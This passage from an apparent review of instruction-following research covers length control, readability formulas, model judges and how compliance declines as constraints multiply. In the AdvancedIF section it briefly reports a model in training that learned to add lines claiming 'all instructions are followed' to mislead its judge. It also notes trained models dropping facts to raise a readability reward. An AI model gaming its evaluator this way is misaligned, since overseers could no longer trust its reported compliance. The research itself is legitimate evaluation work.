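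Another way to test the explanation is to supply the running total from outside. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a separate network to estimate, after every token, how much text remains. It predicts the value

V = −(1 − γⁿ)

where n is the number of tokens left and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. V approaches zero as the end gets near. During writing, the software uses these predictions to favor tokens that lead to a text of the right length. On a version of LIFEBench that measures length in tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact lengths from 30.9 to 64.8, without any change to the model itself. The result is good evidence that Qwen could write texts of about the right length but lacked a reliable signal for steering towards it.

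The same benchmark raises doubts about tokenization as the main cause. *LARFT* names tokenization as one reason why models struggle with word counts, but doesn't test it separately. If the mismatch between words and tokens were the main cause, models should do better when the target is in tokens. Instead, GPT-4o scored 35.5 with token targets, against 49.1 with word targets in the original LIFEBench, and Qwen2.5-7B also did worse. The comparison isn't conclusive, since people rarely discuss text lengths in tokens and models may have learned little about token counts. But it suggests that a model has no ready-made count of its own tokens.

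Reasoning helps with short texts because the model can draft a reply, count its words and revise it before answering. Zhang and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this, but it only partly worked for short targets and failed for long ones. Overall, reasoning raised Claude's score for exact lengths from 55 to 61 and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48 to 44.

Newer models still often miss exact lengths, at least when they have other rules to follow. CSE tests exact word counts between 40 and 60, and its 15 models, most of them from 2026, complied at most 15% of the time on average across prompts with one to twelve constraints. That figure isn't comparable with a LIFEBench score, because CSE gives no credit for a near miss. GPT-5.5 is again an exception. It met 98.4% of the constraints it received alone, which would have been impossible if it had failed every request for an exact word count.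 The strongest model can now mostly hit exactly 50 words when it has no other constraints to follow. CSE doesn't test whether the same is true of 5,000 words.

### Rules about particular places

The bank might also want "growth" in the second sentence of the last paragraph. That is still an inclusion rule, but the model also has to count sentences to follow it.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *LexInstructEval* largely from rules like this. Each rule has three parts: a procedure for finding a piece of text, a relation such as "contains" or "equals", and a value. The procedure can narrow from the whole reply to a paragraph, a sentence, a word and a single letter. Code follows the same procedure to check the result, and its verdicts matched human experts' in 97% of 500 cases. The benchmark has 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese, and many combine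 several rules.

The best of the 31 models, OpenAI's o3, satisfied 70.2% of the instructions, and three other OpenAI reasoning models scored between 65% and 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 50.9%, Claude Opus 4 37.0% and GPT-4o 27.8%. For o3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two models Ren and colleagues examined in detail, adding another level to a procedure usually reduced accuracy more than adding another simple rule.

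This may help explain why models that include a required word 98% of the time in CSE can still do badly on "lexical" benchmarks. However, Ren and colleagues break down their results by difficulty, depth and number of rules, not by inclusion, avoidance and counting.

They also conclude that reasoning models consistently do better than others, but their results only partly support this. The four OpenAI models are far ahead, but DeepSeek's reasoning versions of Qwen score slightly lower than the ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size, with 18.9% against 22.7% at 7 billion parameters and 24.2% against 25.5% at 32 billion. A reasoning model can count sentences before it answers, but it still has to do so and count correctly.

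## Readability targets

The bank also wants its email to score between 70 and 80 on Flesch Reading Ease. Code can check this as exactly as a word count, but the score depends on the number of sentences and syllables as well as words. Models asked for a reading level usually shift the text toward it, but they often miss by several school grades.

Rudolf Flesch published the formula in 1948. Higher scores mean easier text:

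Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The Flesch-Kincaid grade, from 1975, weighs the same two averages differently. It gives a US school grade, so lower numbers mean easier text:

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The constants come from reading tests, as Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*. Flesch fitted his formula to the school grade at which half the pupils scored 75% on standard passages. The 1975 formula predicts the grade at which half of readers can fill in at least 35% of the words missing from a text. Neither formula accounts for what the words mean.

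### What it takes to move the score

Suppose a model drafts an email with 180 words, 12 sentences and 270 syllables. That is 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, so its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 15.225 − 126.9, or about 65, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade is about 8. To reach 75 with sentences of the same length, the email needs about 1.38 syllables per word, or 248 syllables. The model has to cut 22 syllables, which takes seven or eight changes like replacing "approximately" with "about". Any total from 238 to 258 syllables would put the email in the bank's range of 70 to 80.

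Raising the score by shortening the sentences is harder. At 1.5 syllables per word, the email would reach 70 only if its sentences averaged fewer than ten words, and 75 only if they averaged about five.

The result also depends on how the checker splits text into sentences. If four of the 12 are list items with no full stops, a checker that relies on punctuation may count them as one long sentence. This would raise the average sentence length to 20 words and lower the score by 5 points, although no reader would notice a difference.

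As with a word limit, no single sentence shows whether the email meets the target. To hit the target precisely, the model would have to keep running totals of words, sentences and syllables and adjust its wording to fit. Syllables are probably even harder to count than words, because tokens obscure them, as they do spelling.

More likely, a model imitates text that its training data associates with a label such as "5th grade". It would then write more simply for younger readers, as asked, but would not reliably match a particular readability score.

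### Right direction, wrong level

*REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 533 health questions that patients commonly ask, such as "How can I quit smoking?". The researchers asked the models for a 5th-grade reading level and scored the answers against a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6. To measure accuracy, they gave each answer to a second model and checked whether it could use that answer to get a multiple-choice question right.

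The table shows the lowest and highest averages across four types of question, for eight of the models.

| Model | Average grade (target 6) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.7 to 9.4 | 81% to 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8 to 8.8 | 75% to 87% |
| InternLM3 8B | 6.6 to 6.8 | 73% to 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 to 6.6 | 73% to 87% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.3 to 6.1 | 71% to 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7 to 4.7 | 73% to 88% |
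| o4-mini | 3.1 to 4.7 | 81% to 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.8 to 4.5 | 62% to 78% |

Fifteen of the 25 models averaged below grade 6 on all four types of question, and six averaged above it on all four. The paper says models often wrote answers that were too complex, but its results show that writing too simply was more common.

The prompt may be partly responsible, because it seems to have asked for simple sentences, words with few syllables and a length of about 63 tokens, besides a 5th-grade level. A model that wrote at exactly grade 5 would also count as one grade too low.

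Larger models didn't consistently write harder or easier text than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B wrote harder answers than Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen2.5 32B wrote easier ones than Qwen2.5 14B. These grade levels are averages, so they don't show how often a model complied. Qwen2.5 14B averages about grade 6, but it could have written half its answers at grade 4 and half at grade 8.

In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues asked four open models for answers at a 5th-grade, middle-school, high-school or college reading level. The rank correlation between the requested level and the measured grade was between 0.34 and 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The models responded to the request, but their answers were easier to read than requested, especially at the higher levels.

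The scoring exaggerates this shortfall because each target is at the top of its grade range. In the paper's conversion table, middle school covers grades 6 to 9 and high school covers grades 9 to 12, but the targets were 9 and 12. An answer at grade 7.5 is ordinary middle-school text, yet it counts as 1.5 grades too easy.

Newer models are also inconsistent. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models on writing for increasingly expert audiences. The models adjusted the length of their answers in the expected direction at more than 90% of the steps between audiences, but their reading-ease scores didn't fall steadily.

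### Simpler answers that leave things out

Qiu and colleagues also trained three small models to write readable answers, using this reward:

reward = −(|grade − 6| + M + 50 × T)

M is the percentage of the answer's words that appear on a list of 2,058 medical terms, and T is 1 if the answer contains nothing useful and 0 otherwise. During training, the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favor those with rewards above the group's average. The most effective version concentrated the reward on the medical terms themselves.

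That version roughly halved the share of medical terms in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, compared with prompting alone. But its answers led to the correct choice on only 379 of 533 questions, down from 414. In one example, a trained model answering a question about cholesterol drugs mentioned statins but covered all the other kinds in one vague sentence.

This loss isn't surprising given the reward. Only its penalty for useless answers protects content, and cutting medical terms by one percentage point raises the reward as much as moving a whole grade closer to the target. Leaving out drug names is an easy way to cut those terms.

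Qwen2.5 7B had a different result:

| Qwen2.5 7B | Average grade (target 6) | Correct choices out of 533 |
|---|---|---|
| No readability instruction | 7.9 to 9.8 | 451 |
| Prompted to write simply | 3.6 to 5.0 | 395 |
| Trained with the reward | 5.1 to 6.3 | 424 |

For this model, training beat prompting on both readability and accuracy. The prompt had made its answers too simple, and training brought them back up towards grade 6. Some of the accuracy lost through prompting may also be due to the 63-token limit, since a short answer has room for fewer facts.

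The trade-off between readability and accuracy doesn't always hold across models. Answers from o4-mini were about four to six grade levels easier to read than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about as accurate. A stronger model may be better at finding simple words for the same facts, whereas a small model trained on this reward tends to leave facts out.

*Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) trained models for particular reading levels with little loss of accuracy. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B answer each question in 54 ways, varying the requested school grade and the maximum sentence length. They then sorted the answers by actual reading level, using seven readability formulas, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini on each of six levels. On average, these models hit the intended level 36 percentage points more often than prompting did.

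But they measured accuracy with multiple-choice science questions, which shows only that the models could still choose the right answers. Their simplified explanations may still have left out things a pupil needed, which is the kind of loss that Qiu and colleagues found.

### Measuring and editing in a loop

A model that can't measure its own text can still revise it if software does the measuring. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*. They asked for reading passages at five levels of difficulty and scored each one by averaging four grade formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid. The average had to fall within grades 6 to 8 for Level 1, 8 to 10 for Level 2, 10 to 12 for Level 3, 12 to 14 for Level 4 and 14 to 20 for Level 5.

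The first test used a single prompt with no feedback on difficulty and ran 38 jobs on each of three models, 114 in all. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each hit the target difficulty band in 12 jobs (32%), and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 8 (21%). The gap is only four jobs, so it may be due to chance.

Passages for Levels 1 and 2 were about two to three grades too easy, those for Level 3 were about six grades too hard, and those for Levels 4 and 5 were nine to twelve grades too hard. The targets for Levels 2 and 3 are only two grades apart, but the Level 3 passages were about ten grades harder than the Level 2 passages. The models seem to have written in either a simple style or an academic one, with little in between.

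This pattern doesn't match the other studies. Qiu and colleagues found that college-level answers were too easy, and Oh and colleagues say that models write above the level of young children even when told who the audience is. A fixed correction, such as always asking for two grades higher, would therefore work for some requests and make others worse.

The loop starts with an existing passage and a target band:

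1. Code computes the passage's average grade. If it is in the band, the loop stops.
2. If not, code decides whether the words, the sentence structure or both need to change.
3. The model makes that change by replacing words or sentences, without rewriting the whole passage.
4. Code checks what share of the source's names, numbers and keywords the passage still contains. It combines the three shares into a fidelity score (0.45 × names + 0.35 × numbers + 0.20 × keywords) and rejects the edit if the result is below 0.72.
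5. Code also rejects the edit if it neither reaches the band nor brings the grade closer to the middle of it.
6. The loop returns to step 1, for up to five rounds.

In 240 runs, the loop reached the target readability band 92.5% of the time with GPT-5 mini, 95% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 98.8% with Grok 4.1 Fast. It needed fewer than two rounds on average, and the final passages had an average fidelity score of at least 0.92. Each passage used about 9,000 to 20,000 tokens.

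Retrying without the loop would probably not work as well. If attempts were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed only 66% of the time. Real attempts would do worse, because a model that always writes too simply at a given level will tend to repeat the same miss. The loop gives the model a direction to adjust in, much as a running estimate of the remaining text helped Qwen2.5 7B hit exact lengths.

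The two sets of results aren't a controlled comparison, because the models wrote from scratch in the single-prompt test but edited passages from an archive in the loop. Some of those passages may have started close to their targets, which could account for part of the difference in results. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast were in both tests and improved greatly.

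The loop also optimizes the same score that decides whether it has succeeded. Zhou and colleagues accept that this makes their hit rate nearly circular as evidence of how difficult the text is. The hit rate shows that software can move a score into a chosen range, but not that customers will find the email easier. Reaching that range may still be enough for a bank whose rule names the formula.

The fidelity check looks for missing names and numbers but not for changed meanings, so an edit that turned "rates rose by 4.5%" into "rates fell by 4.5%" could pass.

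### Why MOSAIC's rates are higher

In MOSAIC, models met the Flesch target between 42% and 81% of the time with a single prompt, even though the keywords they had to include often lowered the score. These rates are higher than those Zhou and colleagues found, even though MOSAIC's target is narrower than most of theirs. For text with 15 words per sentence, a Reading Ease of 70 to 80 spans only 1.4 grades (5.8 to 7.2), while most of Zhou and colleagues' bands span two.

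The checker is the more likely explanation because it gives partial credit to scores near the target and, as elsewhere in MOSAIC, half credit is enough to pass. Purpura and colleagues don't specify how quickly credit falls with distance from the target. If it reached zero at 20 points outside the target, every score from 60 to 90 would pass, including the example email's score of 65 before any edits.

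MOSAIC also tests only one reading level, which is probably close to that of ordinary marketing copy, so models may often meet it by default. Models missed by about six grades or more at three of Zhou and colleagues' five levels. Even at their easiest level, the closest to MOSAIC's target, some of the misses might have passed in MOSAIC. A text with ten words per sentence and 1.37 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 4.5, well below the 6-to-8 band, but its Reading Ease is 81, one point too high for MOSAIC.

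Qiu and colleagues don't report how often each model hit the target, so their results can't be compared directly with either set of rates. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote well above grade 6 in their test and met MOSAIC's target only 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B came much closer to grade 6 and met MOSAIC's target 77% of the time. This suggests that a model's usual reading level carries over from one kind of writing to another, though two models are weak evidence.

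### Do readers find high-scoring text easier?

The sentence "The bond has a put at par" has seven words and seven syllables. Its Reading Ease is 115 and its Flesch-Kincaid grade is −1, which nominally puts it below kindergarten level. But few of the bank's customers would know that it means the owner can sell the bond back at face value.

The formulas can also rate easy text as difficult. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Readers gave one summary an average of 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The likely cause was vocabulary such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome". The summary explained this term as "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers, but the formulas don't measure whether a term is explained.

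Across all 60 summaries, the correlation with readers' ratings was 0.29 for Reading Ease and 0.16 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade. With so few summaries, that difference could be due to chance. Five language models also rated the summaries, and their ratings correlated more strongly with readers' ratings than any formula did, at between 0.45 and 0.56.

Qiu and colleagues also report that models are bad at recognizing the reading level of a text, especially at high-school and college level, but some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable judgments. The study took its correct answers from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which ignores jargon and assumed knowledge, while its prompt told the models to consider both.

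Flesch wrote that data on how easily adults read a passage "would be far better" than children's test answers, but nobody had such data in 1948. Gruteke Klein and colleagues have since collected some by tracking the eye movements of 638 adults as they read newspaper articles. Each paragraph appeared either in its original form or in a version that language teachers had simplified. They tested whether the difference in readability score between the two versions predicted how much more easily people read the simpler one.

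The formulas predicted this poorly, as did two commercial systems that schools use. So did six language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that replacing the formula with a model judge wouldn't solve the problem. Simple properties of the words worked better, especially how unexpected each word was in context.

This was a demanding test because the two versions of each paragraph were fairly similar. The teachers shortened the average sentence from 21 words to 17, which on its own adds only about 4 points of Reading Ease. A formula that fails to predict the effect of such small edits could still distinguish a children's book from a contract.

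People do seem to notice larger differences. Oh and colleagues asked 108 adults to rank six answers to the same question, one from each of their fine-tuned models. The rankings mostly matched the intended order, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be perfect agreement). But most of the adults were university students estimating what children would understand, and no children took part.

Some participants also pointed out that plain wording can't make every subject easy. One gave the lowest possible mark to a clear explanation of a computer networking term, because young pupils "will struggle with the concept itself".

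## Tone, evidence and other semantic instructions

MOSAIC uses a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, to check whether an email sounds formal or supports its claims, because no formula measures these qualities. All seven models score at least 99% on keeping the requested tone, having a clear purpose and avoiding contradictions. They score lower on giving a reason or evidence for every claim (78% to 93%) and on avoiding unsourced superlatives (66% to 79%).

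Purpura and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that models are good at clear and consistent communication. They may be right, but the scores could also be high because the models write this way without being asked, or because the judge passes emails that a careful reader would fail.

### What models do without being asked

Marketing copy usually has a clear purpose, and a short email about a savings account leaves little room for contradiction. Models might therefore have met many of these instructions without being given them, which may account for much of the high scores.

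The two low scores may have the same explanation, since both rules go against the habits of advertising. Ads often call a product the best without citing anyone. MOSAIC's product descriptions contain no sources, so the only honest way to follow the rule about superlatives is to leave superlatives out. Supporting every claim means adding a reason each time the email praises the product, which most ads don't do.

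Testing this requires a control in which the same judge scores responses to the same prompts with the rule removed. If 98% of emails avoided contradictions without the instruction and 99.9% did with it, the instruction would have changed about 2% of them. Candussio and colleagues ran this kind of control for forbidden words and found that the instruction made a large difference.

Purpura and colleagues don't report a control for MOSAIC, but they already have most of the data for one. Each rule is absent from about half of the prompts, so the judge could also score the responses to those prompts on that rule. Those prompts average about seven constraints, half as many as the prompts that include the rule, so a fair comparison would match the two groups by number of constraints.

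Default compliance can't explain the scores for tone, though. MOSAIC picks the tone at random from four options: empathetic and apologetic, formal and authoritative, enthusiastic and inspiring, or neutral and objective. A model that always wrote enthusiastic emails would fail most of these requests if the judge were strict. Either the models change their tone when asked, or the judge accepts tones that don't match.

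### How much the judge lets through

An email passes even if GPT-4o-mini gives it a neutral 5 out of 10, and the results for one combination of rules suggest that this leniency matters. About one in six prompts that ask for positive language probably also ask for an apologetic tone. It's hard to apologize without mentioning something that went wrong, and the positive-language rule discourages words such as "problem" and "failure". Yet every model scores at least 99.5% on positive language. Even if all of the lowest scorer's failures were apologetic emails, about 97% of its apologetic emails would have passed.

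To validate the judge, Purpura and colleagues asked two expert annotators to check 250 responses. The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.94. What these figures mean depends on the statistic used, which the paper doesn't name.

If 0.82 means that the judge and the annotator gave the same verdict 82% of the time, they disagreed on 18% of the responses. The judge passes about 95% of responses, averaged over its nine rules. If it passed the same share of these 250, it failed only 5%, so it must have passed at least 13% that the annotator failed. In total, the annotator failed between 13% and 23% of the responses, and the judge passed more than three quarters of those. A program that passed every response would have agreed with the annotator between 77% and 87% of the time, about as often as the judge did.

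The other possibility is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each pass 95% of responses at random, they agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). A kappa of 0.82 would then require them to agree on about 98% of responses, which would make the judge very reliable. But 250 responses spread evenly over nine rules leave only about 28 for each, so a rule with a 99% pass rate might have no failures in its sample.

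*LIFT* is detailed enough to show what a figure of about 0.83 can hide. It compares several judges' verdicts with human labels for 305 responses, each labeled for one constraint on content, lists, tables or code snippets. Some judges saw the whole document, and others saw only the passage the constraint applied to.

| Judge | Text it saw | Responses accepted | Failures accepted, out of 78 | Same verdict as people |
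|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Relevant passage | 74% | – | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | Whole document | 96% | 68 | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Relevant passage | 87% | 45 | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | Relevant passage | 78% | 50 | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | Relevant passage | 61% | 30 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 52% | 29 | 59% |

The best judge agrees with people 83% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.47 and it accepts more than half of the failures. The researchers chose the sample partly by an earlier judge's verdicts, so failures may be more common in it than in ordinary responses. The sample also includes no rules about tone.

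The same 305 responses would have a compliance rate of 52% with one judge and 87% with another. Qwen3-8B comes closest to the human rate, but only because its mistakes nearly cancel out. It accepts 50 responses that people rejected and rejects 39 that people accepted.

Where code can also check compliance, it offers a more objective standard for assessing a model judge. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces ManyIFEval, a benchmark that adds between one and ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval. Code can check every instruction. The paper also uses GPT-4o as a judge and compares the share of responses that each method counts as fully compliant. With five instructions, code passed 57% of responses and GPT-4o passed 82%. With more instructions, the shares were 21% and 66%.

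The gap grew from 24 points to 44 because more responses broke a rule, not because the judge passed a larger share of them. In both cases, it must have passed at least 56% of those responses. A judge like this makes a model look better at handling many constraints than it is.

These results don't transfer directly to tone. ManyIFEval's rules involve counting words or spotting punctuation, which is difficult for language models, and GPT-4o may be better at recognizing an apology than at counting 300 words. Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation uses only rules that code can check, which avoids this problem but excludes tone and evidence.

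### How to separate the explanations

Some semantic rules may also be easy for models to follow. A model continues the text it has already written, so an email that opens with an apology will probably stay apologetic, much as a reply that opens with a curly bracket tends to continue as JSON. Unlike a word limit, a tone doesn't require the model to keep a running count. The MOSAIC results don't test this idea, but two experiments could separate it from the alternatives with fairly little effort.

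| Reason for a high score | Emails written without the rule | Emails edited to break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default compliance | Mostly comply | The judge fails them |
| Lenient judge | Mostly pass, whether or not they comply | The judge passes them |
| The model follows the rule easily | Mostly fail | The judge fails them |

Researchers could run the second experiment on tone without any editing, by having the judge check whether the emails written to sound formal also sound enthusiastic. If most pass, the 99% scores are very weak evidence that models follow tone instructions.

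More than one explanation may apply to the same rule. The bank may not care why its emails contain no contradictions. But the reason would matter if it asked for something unusual, such as an advertisement that admits the product's weaknesses, because a model wouldn't do that by default.

The choice of checker also affects comparisons between kinds of constraint. Every model in MOSAIC scores higher on semantic rules (95% to 98%) than on formatting rules (77% to 94%), but GPT-4o-mini checks all of the semantic rules and code checks all of the formatting rules. Some of the difference could therefore come from GPT-4o-mini being more lenient than the code. The scores can't show how much of the difference comes from the type of rule and how much from the checker.

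### Criteria written by experts

Experts can make a judge's task easier by dividing a vague request into specific questions. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote prompts for 1,645 conversations and up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each final reply. The same person wrote the prompt and its criteria, and other experts reviewed the criteria. For a request about hiking trails, the criteria include whether the reply recommends five to eight hikes and lists them from shortest to longest. Code could check several of these criteria, so a benchmark with expert criteria doesn't measure semantic compliance alone.

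OpenAI's o3-mini judges the replies. It had an F1 score of 0.72 against human labels, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Llama 4 Maverick, used as a judge without extra training, scored 0.52. He and colleagues also found that a model in training learned to add lines such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge.

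In AdvancedIF, a reply passes only if it meets every criterion. In November 2025, GPT-5 did best, passing 87% of complex single prompts. It passed 74% of those that relied on instructions from earlier in the conversation and 73% of those that relied on a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. These scores probably understate everyday compliance, because He and colleagues kept only prompts on which a model had failed. Surge AI, the company that supplied the experts, says that frontier models have since largely mastered such constraints, but it gives no newer scores.

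Researchers at the same company then built a harder benchmark, ComplexConstraints, which has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how they write and test each criterion:

1. The expert reads several models' responses and restates what the user wants and why.
2. The expert writes a criterion and grades a sample response by hand.
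3. If the judge gives a different verdict, the expert looks for ambiguous wording and revises it.
4. The expert edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

One criterion required a poem without alliteration, and the judge objected to the phrase "his heart". The expert rewrote the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. The last step directly tests whether the judge is lenient, but only on two versions of one response. Mehta and colleagues don't report how often the judge agrees with experts on other responses.

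Some criteria cover requirements that aren't in the prompt. In one of Surge AI's examples, a restaurant manager asks for a staff schedule, and some employees have religious dietary restrictions. A competent professional would know not to assign them to prepare pork, but a program that searched the prompt for rules wouldn't find that one.

In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 on 38.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 34.9% and GPT-5.4 on 4.9%. These scores look low partly because each task has about 21 criteria. If failures were independent and equally likely on every criterion, then

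rate per criterion = (share of tasks passed)^(1/21)

That gives about 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 87% for GPT-5.4. The true rates would be lower if failures clustered in a few hard tasks. Judging errors add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly marked 2% of met criteria as unmet, a response that met every criterion would fail about a third of the time.

Some models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was far ahead of the leading Claude models on IFBench, but on ComplexConstraints Claude Opus 4.7 passes 33.6% of tasks and a beta version of Grok 4.20 passes 16.9%. With 75 prompts, that gap is a little over two standard errors, so it's probably real. But many tasks involve scheduling or budgets, so Claude may be ahead because it plans better, not because it follows semantic instructions better.

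Scores for each kind of criterion would help settle this. Mehta and colleagues label every criterion as explicit or implicit and objective or subjective, but don't publish separate scores for these groups. He and colleagues divide their results by type of prompt, not by type of criterion.

*LIFT* publishes results by constraint type for models from 2026, and its judged constraints vary in difficulty. Frontier models score close to 100% on including required content. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scores 98%, but three other frontier models score between 73% and 83%. Gemma-4-31B judges both types, so the difference isn't due to a change of judge. For GPT-5 nano, adding judged constraints lowers the score more steeply than adding constraints that code checks. The near-perfect scores for content are less certain, because Gemma-4-31B is the judge that accepted 45 of the 78 failures.

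## Several constraints at once

If a model follows each of ten constraints 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all ten in only about 60% of its replies (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Long lists of constraints would produce many failed replies even if no constraint made another harder to follow. If constraints do interfere with each other, the 95% itself falls as the list grows. Either effect lowers the share of replies that follow every constraint, so the two are easy to confuse.

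### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva designed the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE) to measure how compliance changes with the number of constraints in a prompt. Each prompt combines up to twelve of its 36 types of constraint, in random order. Settings such as the range of word counts stay the same regardless of the number of constraints, so longer lists don't contain stricter rules. A program rejects combinations that no reply could satisfy, such as a forbidden letter that appears in a required word. It rejects about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and 98% of combinations of twelve.

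Averaged over 15 models, the compliance rate falls smoothly with the number of constraints, k:

mean compliance rate = 72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each extra constraint in a prompt lowers the share of constraints that models follow by about 8% of its current value. Vasileva fitted a curve with this decline to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the shares for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of replies that satisfy every constraint falls much faster. With eight constraints, models follow 40.7% of the constraints but satisfy all eight in 5.7% of replies. With twelve, the figures are 29.2% and 1.4%.

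The table shows compliance rates, in percent, for six of the models. The last column gives the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of a model's replies satisfy all of them.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Full success below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
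| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1 | 64.6 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |

Vasileva concludes that models can follow instructions reliably up to five or six constraints, but only the two best models do. Twelve of the 15 fall below a 50% success rate at three constraints or fewer. Even 50% is a low standard, since a bank would hardly call an email system reliable if half its emails broke a rule. Vasileva estimates that most models can handle one or two constraints at a 90% success rate.

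The models' ranking also changes with the number of constraints in a prompt, even though the constraints come from the same pool. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Llama 3.1 405B by 28 points on prompts with one constraint but trails it by 13 on prompts with eight. Some of this reversal comes from how the test handles long reasoning, so it is weaker evidence against the one-capability idea than it would be if it reflected skill alone.

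### More chances to fail, or harder constraints?

GPT-5.5's results roughly separate the two effects. The model follows single constraints 98.4% of the time. If extra constraints only gave it more chances to fail, it would satisfy all seven constraints in 89% of seven-constraint prompts (0.984⁷ = 0.89), but its actual rate is below 50%. Most of its decline therefore comes from each constraint becoming harder to satisfy when others are present. Vasileva describes the decline as "pure multiplicative accumulation", which fits the weaker models better than GPT-5.5, the strongest.

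Coding shows a milder version of the same effect. Zhong and colleagues also attribute the fall in full success to the success rates for individual rules multiplying together. The highest single-rule rate in their everyday tasks was 89%. At that rate, if failures were independent, 56% of programs would follow all five style rules. The best model achieved 47%.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, found that individual constraints were about as hard to follow when a task had several as when it had one. It spread one to three constraints from IFBench over conversations of four to ten user turns and scored only the last reply. Across 14 models, 33.4% of replies succeeded fully when the task had one constraint, 20.5% when it had two, and 12.5% when it had three. The compliance rate for individual constraints stayed between 33% and 40%.

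The two results are closer than they look. Vasileva's curve predicts only a 15% relative drop from one constraint to three, which is easy to miss. Xu and colleagues also kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 could satisfy every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. That filter is harder to pass with three constraints than with one, so the three-constraint tasks that remained may contain easier constraints, which could hide a real decline.

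Constraints on a text can make each other harder to follow because, as Kutomanov (2026) points out in *Instruction Capacity*, they usually aren't separable. Two constraints are separable if each determines only its own part of the answer. A word limit and a list of required words for an email aren't separable, because every sentence the model writes has to serve both. Adding constraints like these makes the task itself harder and also gives the model more to keep track of, and ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish these two effects. Kutomanov cites a limit of 79 characters per line of code, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside five other style rules.

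Kutomanov measured load without this complication by giving GPT-4o mini lists of word replacements to apply to a meaningless text. Each rule affects only its own word, so no rule can interfere with another through the text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The 95% counts individual replacements, so it isn't comparable with CSE's full success, and swapping a word is easier than meeting most of CSE's constraints. But the result suggests that a small, older model can follow dozens of rules at once, and that a limit of five or six constraints depends heavily on what the constraints are.

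### Some constraints decline faster than others

A constraint's compliance rate on its own is a poor guide to its rate in a long list. The constraints below all have rates above 90% on their own. The last column averages over every prompt that contains the constraint, with one to twelve constraints per prompt.

| Constraint | Category in CSE | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | Structural | 100% | 40% |
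| Exact number of sentences | Structural | 100% | 54% |
| First letters of sentences spell a word | Lexical | 99% | 50% |
| Exact number of bullet points | Format | 99% | 67% |
| JSON that describes a given scene | Relational | 93% | 68% |
| Include all the listed words | Lexical | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | Numerical | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid one word | Lexical | 98% | 90% |

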